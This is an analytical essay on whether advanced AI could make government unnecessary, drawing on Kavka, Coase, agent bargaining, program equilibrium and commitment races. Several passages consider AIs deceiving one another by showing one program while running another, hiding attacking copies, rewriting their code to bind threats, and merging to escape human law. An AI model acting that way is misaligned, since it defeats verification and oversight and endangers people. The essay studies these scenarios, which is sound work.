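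Brennan and Freiman doubt that she would be an angel, because a good person would stop if she saw that her conduct was driving her neighbours to set up a police force. *Is Democratic Authority Utopophobic?*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, argues that Kavka has to show that the fighters are allowed to fight, that other people are allowed to stop them, and that nothing gentler than a state would stop them. The post concedes that someone could invent such a case. Suppose the comic-book villain Thanos makes 95% of people believe that everyone else is a mass murderer whom they must kill at once to save the world. They would be blameless, since he forced the belief on them, and the other 5% might have to organise a state to stop the killing.

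In *Prime Justice*, David Estlund (2017) asks what institutions would be right if nobody ever did wrong. Some moral rules would disappear. Leaving a borrowed bicycle unlocked is wrong only because there are thieves, and passing on a secret to even one person is wrong only because there are gossips. But Estlund doubts that contracts, laws, police or jails would become unnecessary. Two families might need the same scarce medicine to save a relative, and without a fair way to decide who gets it, each might be permitted to fight for it. Keeping order might then require commands backed by force, even though neither family had done wrong.

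He also suggests that several complete systems, with different property rules and moral norms, might each be flawless. Flawless people would then have to settle on one, and their goodness would not determine which.

In his earlier book *Democratic Authority*, Estlund argued for a state using a less suitable example. In Prejuria, a town without courts, witnesses say they saw a shopkeeper sneaking out of a rival's store just before it burned down. Her neighbours shun her and sometimes attack her. Estlund proposes that a panel of six randomly chosen citizens hear such cases. Brennan and Freiman reply that good neighbours would have looked into the fire before punishing anyone, and would perhaps have found an electrical fault. They are right about Prejuria, but the medicine case is harder to dismiss because nobody in it is vengeful or careless. The families could toss a coin, but decent people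 disagree about whether a father who lost the toss and grabbed the medicine anyway would be a bad man.

The best objection to Kavka concerns what zealots would do with a state. Suppose the Social Justice Party wins an election and the Honored Tradition Party loses. If the losers accept the result peacefully, Brennan and Freiman argue, they would also have accepted a vote that no state organised. If they don't, the election has only given them something new to fight over. The people most eager to impose their views also have the most reason to seek control of the police. Brennan and Freiman quote Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who compare political office to a monopoly sold at auction, where the highest bidders will include those who intend to exploit it most.

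This leaves out the people a state can restrain, those who would defy a private ruling but would not take on the police. A constitution can also make capture harder, as Madison's rival branches are meant to do, and a panel picked at random, like Estlund's, has no seats for zealots to campaign for. Brennan and Freiman grant that the evidence on both sides is speculative, but they favor anarchism by default because threatening people needs a justification. They also accept that this presumption would give way if conflict were likely to be much worse without a state. Their conclusion therefore depends a good deal on which side bears the burden of proof.

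Freiman had made a related demand in his 2017 book *Unequivocal Justice*, that theorists not assume people act morally in government but immorally in the marketplace. In a review of the book, Andrew I. Cohen replies on behalf of its critics that a society can make its referees behave differently from the players by selecting and training them and heavily punishing corrupt ones. Cohen expects Freiman to agree that people need referees and to deny only that the referee must be a state.

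The two sides hardly disagree about rules. The good campers follow the traditions of the campsite and make new rules by discussion, or accept what a few careful members suggest when there is no time to discuss. Brennan and Freiman write that a good society "would no doubt include institutions", by which they mean rules that structure cooperation. In *Government Is Not a Necessary Evil*, James R. Rogers draws on Christian theology to reach a similar view. He argues that if Adam had never sinned, people would still have needed someone to announce where one plot of land ended and the next began, because even well-meaning neighbours would otherwise waste time working it out. Nobody would have had to enforce the boundaries. Ideal anarchism is therefore an argument against the state, and it doesn't support the claim that rules would be unnecessary.

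### Which of the angels' limits a superintelligence would lack

Most arguments that angels would need government start from something the angels cannot see, know or agree on. A superintelligence would probably help most with what they cannot see. If machines could check every contribution to a common project and report it honestly, Virginians would know what Arizonans had paid, and Rawls's assurance problem would be much smaller. Machines might also find the electrical fault before anyone suspected Ms. Powers.

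Faster thinking reduces the need for rules less than one might expect. Rogers's neighbours want boundaries so that they don't have to deliberate over each furrow. A machine that thinks much faster can deliberate more, but it may also have far more to settle with other machines that are just as fast.

Moral disagreement is the limit that matters most to Kavka's argument. Brennan and Freiman mention a higher standard than his, on which an angel must be flawless as well as blameless. Someone who gives a thirsty stranger a bottle marked "water" that turns out to contain poison is blameless, but may still have done the wrong thing. If Kavka's angels never made even that sort of mistake, they would presumably never disagree about what was right and would have nothing to fight about. Brennan and Freiman don't use this standard because it would make their job too easy, but a defender of the no-rules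 claim needs it and has to show that sufficiently intelligent beings would meet it.

Without that, Kavka's dynamic could run faster among machines than among angels. Copying a program is quicker than educating a child, and owners who want to win disputes have a reason to copy the programs that don't give way. A machine that could restore itself from a backup might lose so little in a fight that the model's figures for mild fights applied, and uncompromisers would take over completely. Ruinous fights would keep uncompromisers rare, but the model assumes that the losers survive to have another dispute. With a tenth of the population uncompromising, one dispute in a hundred would still end in a fight, which is far too many if a single fight could also destroy bystanders.

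A lone superintelligence would have no equals to fight, so the relevant claim would be Madison's second, that government by angels would need no controls. Kavka planned to argue against this claim in *Governing Angels*, a book he was still writing. His account of angels already gives one reason to doubt it. If the ruler sincerely believed that experimenting on monkeys was as bad as experimenting on children, it would stop all experiments on monkeys, and the families of patients who might have benefited would want some way to appeal.

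## Economic theory: whether costless bargaining could replace regulation

Kavka's angels needed a state because some of them refused to bargain. Economists usually assume that people will sell almost anything at the right price. The British economist Ronald Coase argued that such people could settle conflicts over smoke, noise and straying animals without a regulator, as long as bargaining cost them nothing. If AI agents made bargaining nearly free, much regulation might be unnecessary.

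### Coase's argument

Suppose a factory's smoke does $500 of damage a year to the laundry next door, and a filter that would stop the smoke costs $300 a year. If the laundry has a legal right to clean air, the factory buys the filter because that is cheaper than paying for the damage. If the factory has a right to smoke, the laundry can offer it $400 to fit the filter, and each gains $100. The factory fits the filter in both cases. If the filter cost $800, the smoke would continue whoever held the right, though a laundry with a right to clean air could charge the factory at least $500 for permission.

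*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) gives the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. The first steer destroys $1 worth of crops a year, the second another $2 and the third another $3. Coase leaves the rancher's profit open, so suppose he makes $2.50 on each steer before paying for any damage and has room for three. If the law makes him pay for the crops, he keeps two steers, since the third would cost him more than it earns. If the law lets his cattle roam, the farmer will pay up to $3 to be rid of the third steer and the rancher will accept anything above $2.50, so the rancher again keeps two. But the farmer is much better off under the first law, because under the second he loses $3 worth of crops and also has to pay the rancher.

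Coase thought that people misdescribe these cases when they ask how to restrain the party that does the harm. Protecting the farmer harms the rancher, so the question is which harm to allow. Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) recounts one of his examples, *Sturges v. Bridgman* (1879), in which noise from a London confectioner's heavy machinery kept the doctor next door from working. The confectioner could not easily make sweets without the noise.

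Coase called the assumption that bargaining is free "very unrealistic". When smoke drifts over a whole city, the transaction costs of dealing with everyone affected can exceed the gains from a bargain, and Coase accepted that direct government regulation might then be better.

### Krier's personal agents

AI agents could do most of the work that makes transaction costs so high. In the 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier imagined a world where everyone has a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and can negotiate with millions of other agents. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

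One of his examples is a street where a child has asthma. Her family's agent announces a high price for diesel trucks to drive past. A delivery truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour and picks the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, all the agents on the street drop their prices to zero, or even pay to clear the road, because the residents want her to get there quickly. An escrow account, which holds the money until both sides have done their part, handles most enforcement.

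Agents could also organise people who are too scattered to organise themselves, which is probably the most attractive part of the proposal. Today a polluter can often ignore such people because each has too little at stake to hire a lawyer. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could immediately form a coalition and name a single price for the residents' consent.

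Krier would not replace all rules with bargaining. He would have people vote on questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, with equal votes regardless of wealth. If a trucking company refuses to pay the fee it agreed to, a court must be able to make it pay. The state must also forbid some actions outright, because someone who intends to release a pathogen will not bargain. Krier explicitly rejects abolishing the state, but he would have it stop planning people's affairs and become a "framework guarantor" that defines property, enforces contracts, punishes crime and protects constitutional rights.

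### What happens when everyone can bargain for free

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). They expect AI agents to make markets more efficient by cutting the costs of searching, communicating and writing contracts. They also expect congestion and price obfuscation, and they leave the net effect on people's welfare as an open empirical question. Despite its title, the paper is about agents that shop, negotiate and apply for jobs, and they set superintelligence aside in a footnote.

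Job applications show how congestion arises. Writing a good cover letter used to take an evening, so employers could take one as a sign that the applicant was serious. An agent can write a thousand in a few hours. Each applicant has good reason to use an agent, but easier communication then creates a new externality, because employers have to read many more letters and can no longer tell from them who wants the job.

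Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by making some actions costly again, for example by charging people for each post. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets websites charge AI agents for visiting. These charges work by making communication more expensive. Coase might have recognised them as prices for a nuisance, but they are rules, because the platform sets them as general conditions that every user has to accept.

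Price obfuscation means making prices hard to compare, for instance with hidden fees or confusing bundles. The internet mostly did not lead sellers to charge the same price for the same thing, although many economists had predicted it would by making comparison easy. Shahidi and colleagues think sellers may respond to clever shopping agents with more sophisticated obfuscation. Making both buyers and sellers more intelligent would not obviously end this contest.

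Agents also make it easier for one person to pose as many people. On Krier's street, somebody could invent forty asthmatic residents and collect forty clean-air fees. Shahidi and colleagues discuss possible defences such as digital identity cards and iris scans. Any of these would need a standard for who counts as a separate person, and residents could not negotiate that standard separately with each driver.

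Some businesses will also want to keep bargaining difficult. David Rothschild warns in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a published comment on the NBER paper, that large platforms could stop their customers' agents from talking to agents elsewhere. Switching to a competitor would stay difficult, and the platform would keep more of the gains. Better technology cannot remove a barrier that a business profits from maintaining, unless customers can get around it or a rule forbids it.

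Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, add that people with more capable agents may win better deals. They also compare fast agent markets with the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have set off. They want guardrails in place beforehand because people often could not step in during such a crash.

These problems might all have solutions. Even if agents were honest, equally capable and free to talk to anyone, economic theory gives several reasons why their principals, the people they act for, would sometimes fail to make deals that could benefit everybody.

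### Someone has to assign the rights

Bargaining requires an initial assignment of rights because, as Coase himself says, the market otherwise has nothing to transfer. The farmer can pay the rancher to keep a smaller herd only if both know whether the cattle may roam. On Krier's street, truck drivers pay the residents if the residents have a right to clean air, but the residents pay the drivers to stay away if the drivers have a right to use the road. Krier calls the choice of initial rights constitutional and would begin with those that courts have worked out over centuries, leaving changes to democratic politics.

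Who holds the legal right at the start can also change what people end up doing, even when bargaining is free. Suppose a tenant with $200 to spare lives next to a nightclub that earns $500 from a night of loud music. If the club has a right to make noise, it will, because she can offer at most $200 for a quiet night. If she has a right to quiet, she might refuse to sell it for less than $1,000, and the club would stay silent. In either case, there is no trade that both would accept. Coase's prediction that the law would not affect the size of the herd works for two businesses that care only about profit, but less well for people who have little money and care about things like sleep.

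Costless bargaining can even reward threats. Coase concedes that a rancher whose cattle are allowed to roam could keep extra steers just to make the farmer pay him to remove them, but argues that this would not change the size of the herd in the long run. He may be right, but the farmer would still be poorer, and an AI agent could make such threats to thousands of farmers in an afternoon. A rule against charging to withdraw a threat would solve the problem, but farmers and ranchers would first have to agree on which offers count as threats.

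Better AI could keep perfect land records and predict what would happen under each assignment of rights, but the tenant and the club would still want different assignments. They also couldn't bargain over who gets the first right, because they would need an earlier right to bargain with.

### What each side keeps secret

In Coase's example, the rancher and the farmer each know what a steer is worth to the other, but real bargainers usually don't know each other's values and have reason to misstate their own. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this can prevent trades that would benefit both sides, under any bargaining procedure.

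Suppose someone is selling a used guitar. It is worth some amount between 0 and 1 to the seller and some amount between 0 and 1 to the buyer, in units of $100. Every amount is equally likely, the two values are independent, and each person knows only their own. Ideally, they would trade whenever the guitar is worth more to the buyer. The gain from a trade is the gap *d* between their values. Gaps above zero have probability density 1 − *d*, so if they trade whenever the gap is at least *c*, the expected gain is

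∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, taken from *c* to 1, which equals 1/6 − *c*²/2 + *c*³/3.

If they make every worthwhile trade, *c* is 0 and the expected gain is 1/6, or about $16.67. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, without a subsidy, the best procedure that either side may refuse produces a trade only when the gap is at least 1/4, which reduces the expected gain to 9/64, or about $14.06. That loses only about 16% of the possible gain, but seven in sixteen of the worthwhile trades, those with the smallest gaps, never happen.

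In one procedure that does this well, both sides name a price at the same moment and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the guitar at $40 does best to ask for about $51.67, and a buyer who values it at $60 does best to offer about $48.33. They fail to trade, although any price between $40 and $60 would have suited both. Asking them to be honest does not help, because each would do better by misstating what the guitar is worth to them.

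An outsider could make it worthwhile for the buyer and seller to be honest by giving each of them the whole gain from the trade. The buyer would pay only what the guitar was worth to the seller, $40, and the seller would receive what it was worth to the buyer, $60. The outsider would supply the missing $20. On average, this would cost the outsider 1/6 per attempted sale, equal to the average gain from trade.

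Faster agents would not change these figures, since the proof covers every possible sequence of offers. But simpler procedures do nearly as well as the best one. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, calculate that posting a price of $50 for the guitar yields an expected gain of 1/8, or three quarters of the ideal. The losses also disappear as the number of buyers and sellers grows, which helps in a market for guitars but much less in a dispute between a factory and the only laundry next to it.

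AI might remove the secrecy itself if an agent could prove what its owner was willing to pay. Buyers with low values would gladly show the proof to get a low price. Sellers would then assume that anyone who refused had a high value, so buyers with middling values would want to show theirs too, and eventually nearly everyone would. This would solve much of the problem, but an agent can prove only the information it has. A buyer could tell it that she hardly wanted the guitar, or tell it nothing. People may not know their own values either, as Shahidi and colleagues point out.

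A rule could also solve the problem by requiring people to take part in a trading procedure. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention procedures, found by earlier economists, that achieve every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. Some people would expect to lose by taking part, so someone would have to compel them or get them to sign up before they knew what the goods were worth to them.

A defender of Coase can reply that secrecy is just another transaction cost, and *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) treats it as a fundamental one. Under that definition, bargaining without transaction costs would reach every good deal. But it would require agents that know what the other side is keeping secret, which is a much larger assumption than agents that negotiate quickly.

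### Large groups

Private information is a greater obstacle to bargaining when many people have to agree. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose. If these values are independent, then under very mild conditions the chance that the group approves a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

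For example, suppose that cleaning a river would cost a city $45 per resident. Half of the residents value a clean river at $100 and half at $20, but nobody can tell which are which. The average is $60, so the cleaning is worth its cost. In a city of a million, the value one resident reports hardly affects whether the river is cleaned, but it does affect how much that resident pays. Residents who value the river at $100 therefore claim to value it at $20. Without forcing anyone to pay, the city can collect at most $20 per resident, which is too little to clean the river.

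Brennan and Freiman's proposed assurance contract for draining a meadow avoided this difficulty because the organiser asked each person for less than the drained meadow was worth to them. If a river organiser asked everyone for $45, half the city would refuse because the project really was worth less than that to them.

Krier acknowledges that some people will hold out, and suggests that homeowners negotiating with a developer could form a bargaining club. Each member tells the software the lowest payment they would accept, and the software makes the developer one offer with the same price for everyone. He argues that exaggerating would be pointless, since a member's figure can block the deal but can't increase their own payment. This isn't quite right, because the highest minimum sets the price. If three owners want at least $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, the lowest common price that satisfies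 them all is $30,000. The third owner can raise it to $40,000 by claiming that as her minimum, and she will profit if the developer can afford it.

The project could still fail even if every owner answered honestly. Suppose the lowest payments that a hundred owners would accept are spread evenly between $10,000 and $30,000. The developer has to pay each of them close to $30,000. A project worth $25,000 per home would fail, even though the owners would accept $20,000 on average.

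Krier proposes measures to deter owners from blocking projects. Owners who name extravagant prices might pay a tax on the price they name or lose voting weight, and a coalition that vetoes a project would have to reimburse everyone harmed by the veto. These measures might work well, but they would have to be compulsory, because an owner who intends to hold out will not volunteer for them. Requiring reimbursement also changes the initial rights, because owners can no longer refuse without paying.

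AI could help more with goods that sellers can withhold from people who don't pay. If the cleaned river were a fenced swimming lake, the city could sell $100 passes to half the residents and raise $50 per resident, enough to cover the cost. Cheap sensors and automatic payments would allow such charges in more places. But the other half would miss a swim they value at $20, even though letting them in would cost nothing. Nor could anyone charge for clean air this way, because people who didn't pay would still breathe it.

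A machine could also estimate what the river is worth to each resident from how they live. Once people learned that walking by the river raised their bill, some would walk elsewhere. The city could use a cruder remedy and impose a compulsory tax of $45 on each resident. Half the residents would gain $55 and the other half would lose $25, for an average gain of $15, but the losers would not have agreed to the tax.

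### Deals that keep coming apart

Bargaining can fail even when nobody has secrets. In 1981 the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen gave an example with two factories, A and B, and a laundry, C, that suffers from their smoke. Alone, A makes a profit of $3,000, B $8,000 and C $24,000. By cooperating, A and B can make $15,000 together, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. All three together can make $40,000, the highest total possible.

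The three firms can't divide the $40,000 in a way that lasts, because some pair could always do better by leaving. To prevent that, A and B must get at least $15,000 between them, A and C at least $31,000, and B and C at least $36,000. These minimums add up to $82,000. That total includes each firm's share twice, so the three would need at least $41,000.

In practice the negotiations could go round like this, with amounts in thousands of dollars:

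| Who has a deal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 4.75 | 9.75 | 25.5 |
| B and C leave together | 3 | 10 | 26 |
| A wins C over | 4 | 8 | 27 |
| B wins A over | 5 | 10 | 24 |
| C brings everyone back | 5.2 | 10.2 | 24.6 |

Every change benefits each firm that makes it. At the end B and C have $34,800 between them but could make $36,000 on their own, so they have reason to leave again.

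Free bargaining makes this worse. If a breakaway pair had to spend $1,000 on lawyers, B and C would get only $35,000 by leaving. The first row of the table gives them $35,250, so they would stay. The other pairs would have no reason to leave either. Agents that made breakaway deals free would remove the cost that had kept the best agreement together.

The instability also depends on who has which rights. Aivazian and Callen found that a stable division exists under a different initial assignment, which contradicts the idea that the starting point affects only who gets rich. In his reply the same year, Coase showed little interest in what would happen in a world without transaction costs. That is reasonable for an economist who studied real markets, but it doesn't help someone who expects AI to create such a world. *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem: Inefficiency and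 Cycling* (Aivazian, Callen and McCracken, 2009) later examined the problem in experiments.

Better AI seems more likely to remove this obstacle than any other. Agents could foresee the cycle and sign contracts with large penalties for leaving. Even if B and C signed first and shut A out, they could later invite A in and share the extra $1,000 that all three can make together. But A would probably end up with less than $4,750, so every firm would rush to avoid being the one left out. Somebody would also have to enforce the contracts, unless the agents could bind themselves. The stakes here are small, because any pair and the firm left out still make $39,000 in total.

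### Orders instead of bargains

Coase had also asked why so much economic activity involves no bargaining. A baker's employees, for example, do not negotiate over who takes the next tray out of the oven. Inside a firm, a manager decides, because giving an order often costs less than making a deal. AI could reduce the cost of giving orders as well as the cost of making deals, so cheaper bargaining might not lead to more of it.

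In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, another NBER paper, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that advanced AI would favour central control. They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 objection to central planning. Hayek held that a distant planner could not collect local knowledge, such as what a shopkeeper knows about her street, and that no single mind could process it all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens both parts of this objection, because it turns local know-how into data that a company can copy to its headquarters and lets headquarters use far more data at once.

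Their model compares a headquarters that owns all the assets with local managers who each own their own. Let *λ* be the factor by which running the assets together multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, and *α* the share of the original return that the manager could achieve alone. With two managers, central ownership is more efficient whenever

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

If a manager could achieve a fifth of the return alone, central ownership is certain to win once coordination raises returns by more than 60%. With *N* managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of them, the condition becomes

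*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For a hundred shops with the same *α*, central ownership is guaranteed to be better if *λ* is at least about 2.4 when headquarters can keep track of fifty shops, or about 1.2 if AI lets it keep track of all hundred. It can also be better at lower values of *λ*.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig illustrate the trend with the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies. In the 1980s its headquarters used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said that a manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. Across American retailing, the share of sales and employment in shops outside chains fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. This evidence fits the argument, but it concerns satellite links and sales databases rather than advanced AI, and many other things changed in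 retailing over that period.

They also give reasons why some decisions would stay local. Machines may still handle rare cases poorly, and a vehicle on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Laws or customers may require a human judge or pilot. They still expect much more centralisation overall if AI becomes good enough at nearly all mental work.

This is a problem for Krier, who relies on Hayek to explain why planners fail, because his own proposal needs agents that turn people's unspoken wishes into prices that machines can read. If an agent can learn that someone tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, a city government with the same data could write that into its noise rules. Krier would then need a better argument against planning than the planner's ignorance, such as privacy or the danger of letting one organisation know so much.

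### Promises by the powerful

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power. Bargaining is especially weak against political power because no higher authority can hold a ruler to a promise not to abuse power. Krier takes this argument from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has written about a "political Coase theorem".

A ruler might make $5 billion a year from a monopoly on the country's ports that costs its merchants $30 billion a year. The merchants would be willing to pay $10 billion a year to have the ports opened, which would leave both sides better off. But the ruler could take the first payment and keep the monopoly, or open the ports and then seize the merchants' new profits. Handing over power in exchange for a pension wouldn't be safe for the ruler either, since the new rulers could stop paying it. So even though everyone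 can see the deal and bargaining is free, nobody makes it, because neither side can trust the other to keep its promises.

Krier suggests that public prices would make theft and bribery more obvious, and that automated audits could catch officials who abuse their positions. Both would help against a corrupt minister, because someone else in the government can dismiss him, but they would help less against a ruler who controls the audits. Publicity hurts rulers who depend on voters, lenders or soldiers, and a ruler with automated police and tax collectors would depend less on those groups.

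Better bargaining agents therefore can't remove this obstacle by themselves. Even if they wrote the merchants a perfect contract in a second, the merchants still wouldn't know what would happen if the ruler broke it. That might change if the ruler were a machine that could prove to outsiders that it would keep its promises.

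## Game theory: whether machines could bind themselves without law

In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares suggest that an AI might be able to inspect another AI's mind to check whether it will steal from it. A merchant can't check a ruler's promises this way. If existing minds were too hard to read, AIs could redesign themselves to be more readable. They could also supervise the building of a new AI that all of them trusted to represent their joint interests, or fuse into one mind. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this might be a lot of trouble, but parties who can guarantee that they won't betray each other can make many deals that people cannot.

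The computer engineer Wei Dai had earlier compared AIs to companies. Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge. If they trade, they face transaction costs and miss some good deals because of secrecy. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on others, because managers may pursue their own interests instead of the owners'. In a mailing-list message titled *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to pursue their combined aims.

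The economist Robin Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need the locals to respect their property but not to share their values, so Hanson wanted robots to keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect people. Dai later replied, in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), that AIs that could merge would have "no reason to use laws" among themselves, so trying to preserve human law for their use would probably be futile.

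### A program that recognises its copy

Game theorists' simple model of promises between machines that can read each other starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting is the better choice for each player whatever the other does, as refusing to compromise is in mild conflicts between Kavka's angels. Two selfish players who meet only once therefore both defect and get 1 each.

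Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game so that the players submit computer programs to choose for them. A program is a set of instructions, but it is also a text that other programs can read. Both players can submit this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so cooperation is stable even though they meet only once and no court enforces it.

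One extra space in either text would make both programs defect. Later researchers found sturdier versions. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other. One such program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two of these programs will cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove that much, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate. Both programs find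 this proof and cooperate.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that needs no proofs. It cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates it in turn, for 20 levels on average, until one simulation cooperates by chance. Every level above copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects would get only 1.2 on average against it.

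### Which deal the programs enforce

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain very different deals. A deal works as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the other tried to minimize its payoff, which is 1 in this game. Players A and B could both submit the same program, under which A always cooperates and B defects half the time, but both defect if the submitted programs differ. A then gets 3 or 0, an average of 1.5, and B gets 3 or 5, an average of 4. A would prefer the even deal, but changing its own program would leave it with at most 1.

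B could push further by defecting with probability *q*. A then gets 3(1 − *q*) and B gets 3 + 2*q*. A has no reason to leave until *q* exceeds 2/3, at which point B gets about 4.33. Programs that always defect are stable too, since neither player can do better against such a program than by defecting.

Suppose the players are considering only the even text and the text that favours B. Their results, with A's first, are:

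| | B submits the even text | B submits the lopsided text |
|---|---|---|
| A submits the even text | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A submits the lopsided text | 1, 1 | 1.5, 4 |

The players have to choose matching texts, just as two drivers have to choose the same side of the road, but here they disagree about which match is better. Reading each other's code shows them what the other has chosen, not which text they should both choose. Sturdier programs don't settle this either. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) describes programs that simulate each other and can sustain a much wider range of deals than Oesterheld's, which gives the players more to disagree about. These programs can't sustain every deal that Tennenholtz's can unless both have access to the same random numbers.

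Merging has the same gap. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it. If two AIs merge by combining theirs, the new AI might maximise

*U* = *w* × *U*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *U*<sub>B</sub>,

where *w* is the weight on A's wishes. The merged AI would need no contract with itself, but A and B would first have to agree on *w*, and A wants it to be higher than B does.

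### Whether the displayed code is the code that runs

In Tennenholtz's model, players give their programs to a shared computer that lets the programs compare their texts and reliably runs those same texts. Machines without a court would have to find or build a computer that both sides trusted. Tennenholtz adds that this computer need not carry out the programs' decisions, so something else would have to make a player cooperate after its program had chosen to. He deals with faulty programs by assuming that anyone who submits one suffers a large loss, which somebody would have to impose in real life.

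An AI could cheat by showing one program and running another. It could also run the program it had shown while a second copy of the AI, hidden on another machine and not bound by any promise, prepared an attack.

Building a third AI together is a good partial answer. Both sides could watch the construction and gradually hand over their resources to it, so that neither ever had much to gain by backing out. Each would still need to know that the other had handed over everything, which would require searching the world for hidden machines as well as reading a program.

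Reading another machine's mind may also be hard. Today's AI systems consist largely of billions of learned numbers, and engineers who can see every number still can't reliably predict what a system will do in a new situation. A superintelligence would probably be much better at reading such a mind, but that mind would be about as clever as its reader and might have something to hide. Redesign therefore matters a great deal to Yudkowsky and Soares's case, because a machine that wants others to trust it has a reason to make itself easy to check.

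### Racing to commit

Once B has visibly committed to the lopsided text, A does best to accept, because 1.5 is better than 1. If A had committed to the even text first, B would have accepted 3. So each wants to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this could end in disaster. It considers agents that judge actions only by their consequences. Such agents make threats whenever they expect others to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they worry about their reputation. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver notices in time, but if both do it at once, they crash.

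In such a race, an AI can effectively go second even if it acts earlier. If it predicts a rival's commitment before choosing its own, it has already let the rival go first, so learning about a rival can be a disadvantage.

Good intentions might not prevent conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but measure fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the split with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose they are dividing 100 power stations, and one AI could use all of them but the other only 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, which is two thirds of what each could use. If each has committed to the method that favours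 it, they demand about 117 stations in total. Each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

Kokotajlo argues that even two superintelligent AIs may commit while they still know too little. Both would benefit if both thought longer, but each can benefit by committing sooner. Being bad at commitment partly protects people. As a toddler, a friend of his threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and she was lucky that she could not bind herself to do it. An AI could bind itself by changing its code. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one, and he allows that AIs might avoid it.

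*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 blog post, argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid disastrous clashes between commitments. Four days after publishing it, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains why an AI might not want a clause that cancels any demand in conflict with another AI's. Suppose two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before they discover that they have jointly claimed 120%. An AI with the clause would avoid this, but the other AI could exploit the clause by demanding more and waiting for the first AI to back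 down.

### Why rational parties still fight

Countries also have to make promises that no court can enforce, and they sometimes go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why they fight even when their leaders are rational. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be a peaceful division that both prefer.

Fearon illustrates this with two parties dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if the stake is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and war costs A and B *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> respectively, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

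Secrets can keep the two sides from finding this range. If both are sure of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no division of $100 will satisfy them both. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree about the odds, so such disagreements must come from private information. The leaders could share it, but a side may get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, and a side that reveals how it plans to win may no longer be able to win that way. Mind inspection would stop the exaggeration, but an AI that let a rival inspect its mind would also reveal its plans and weaknesses.

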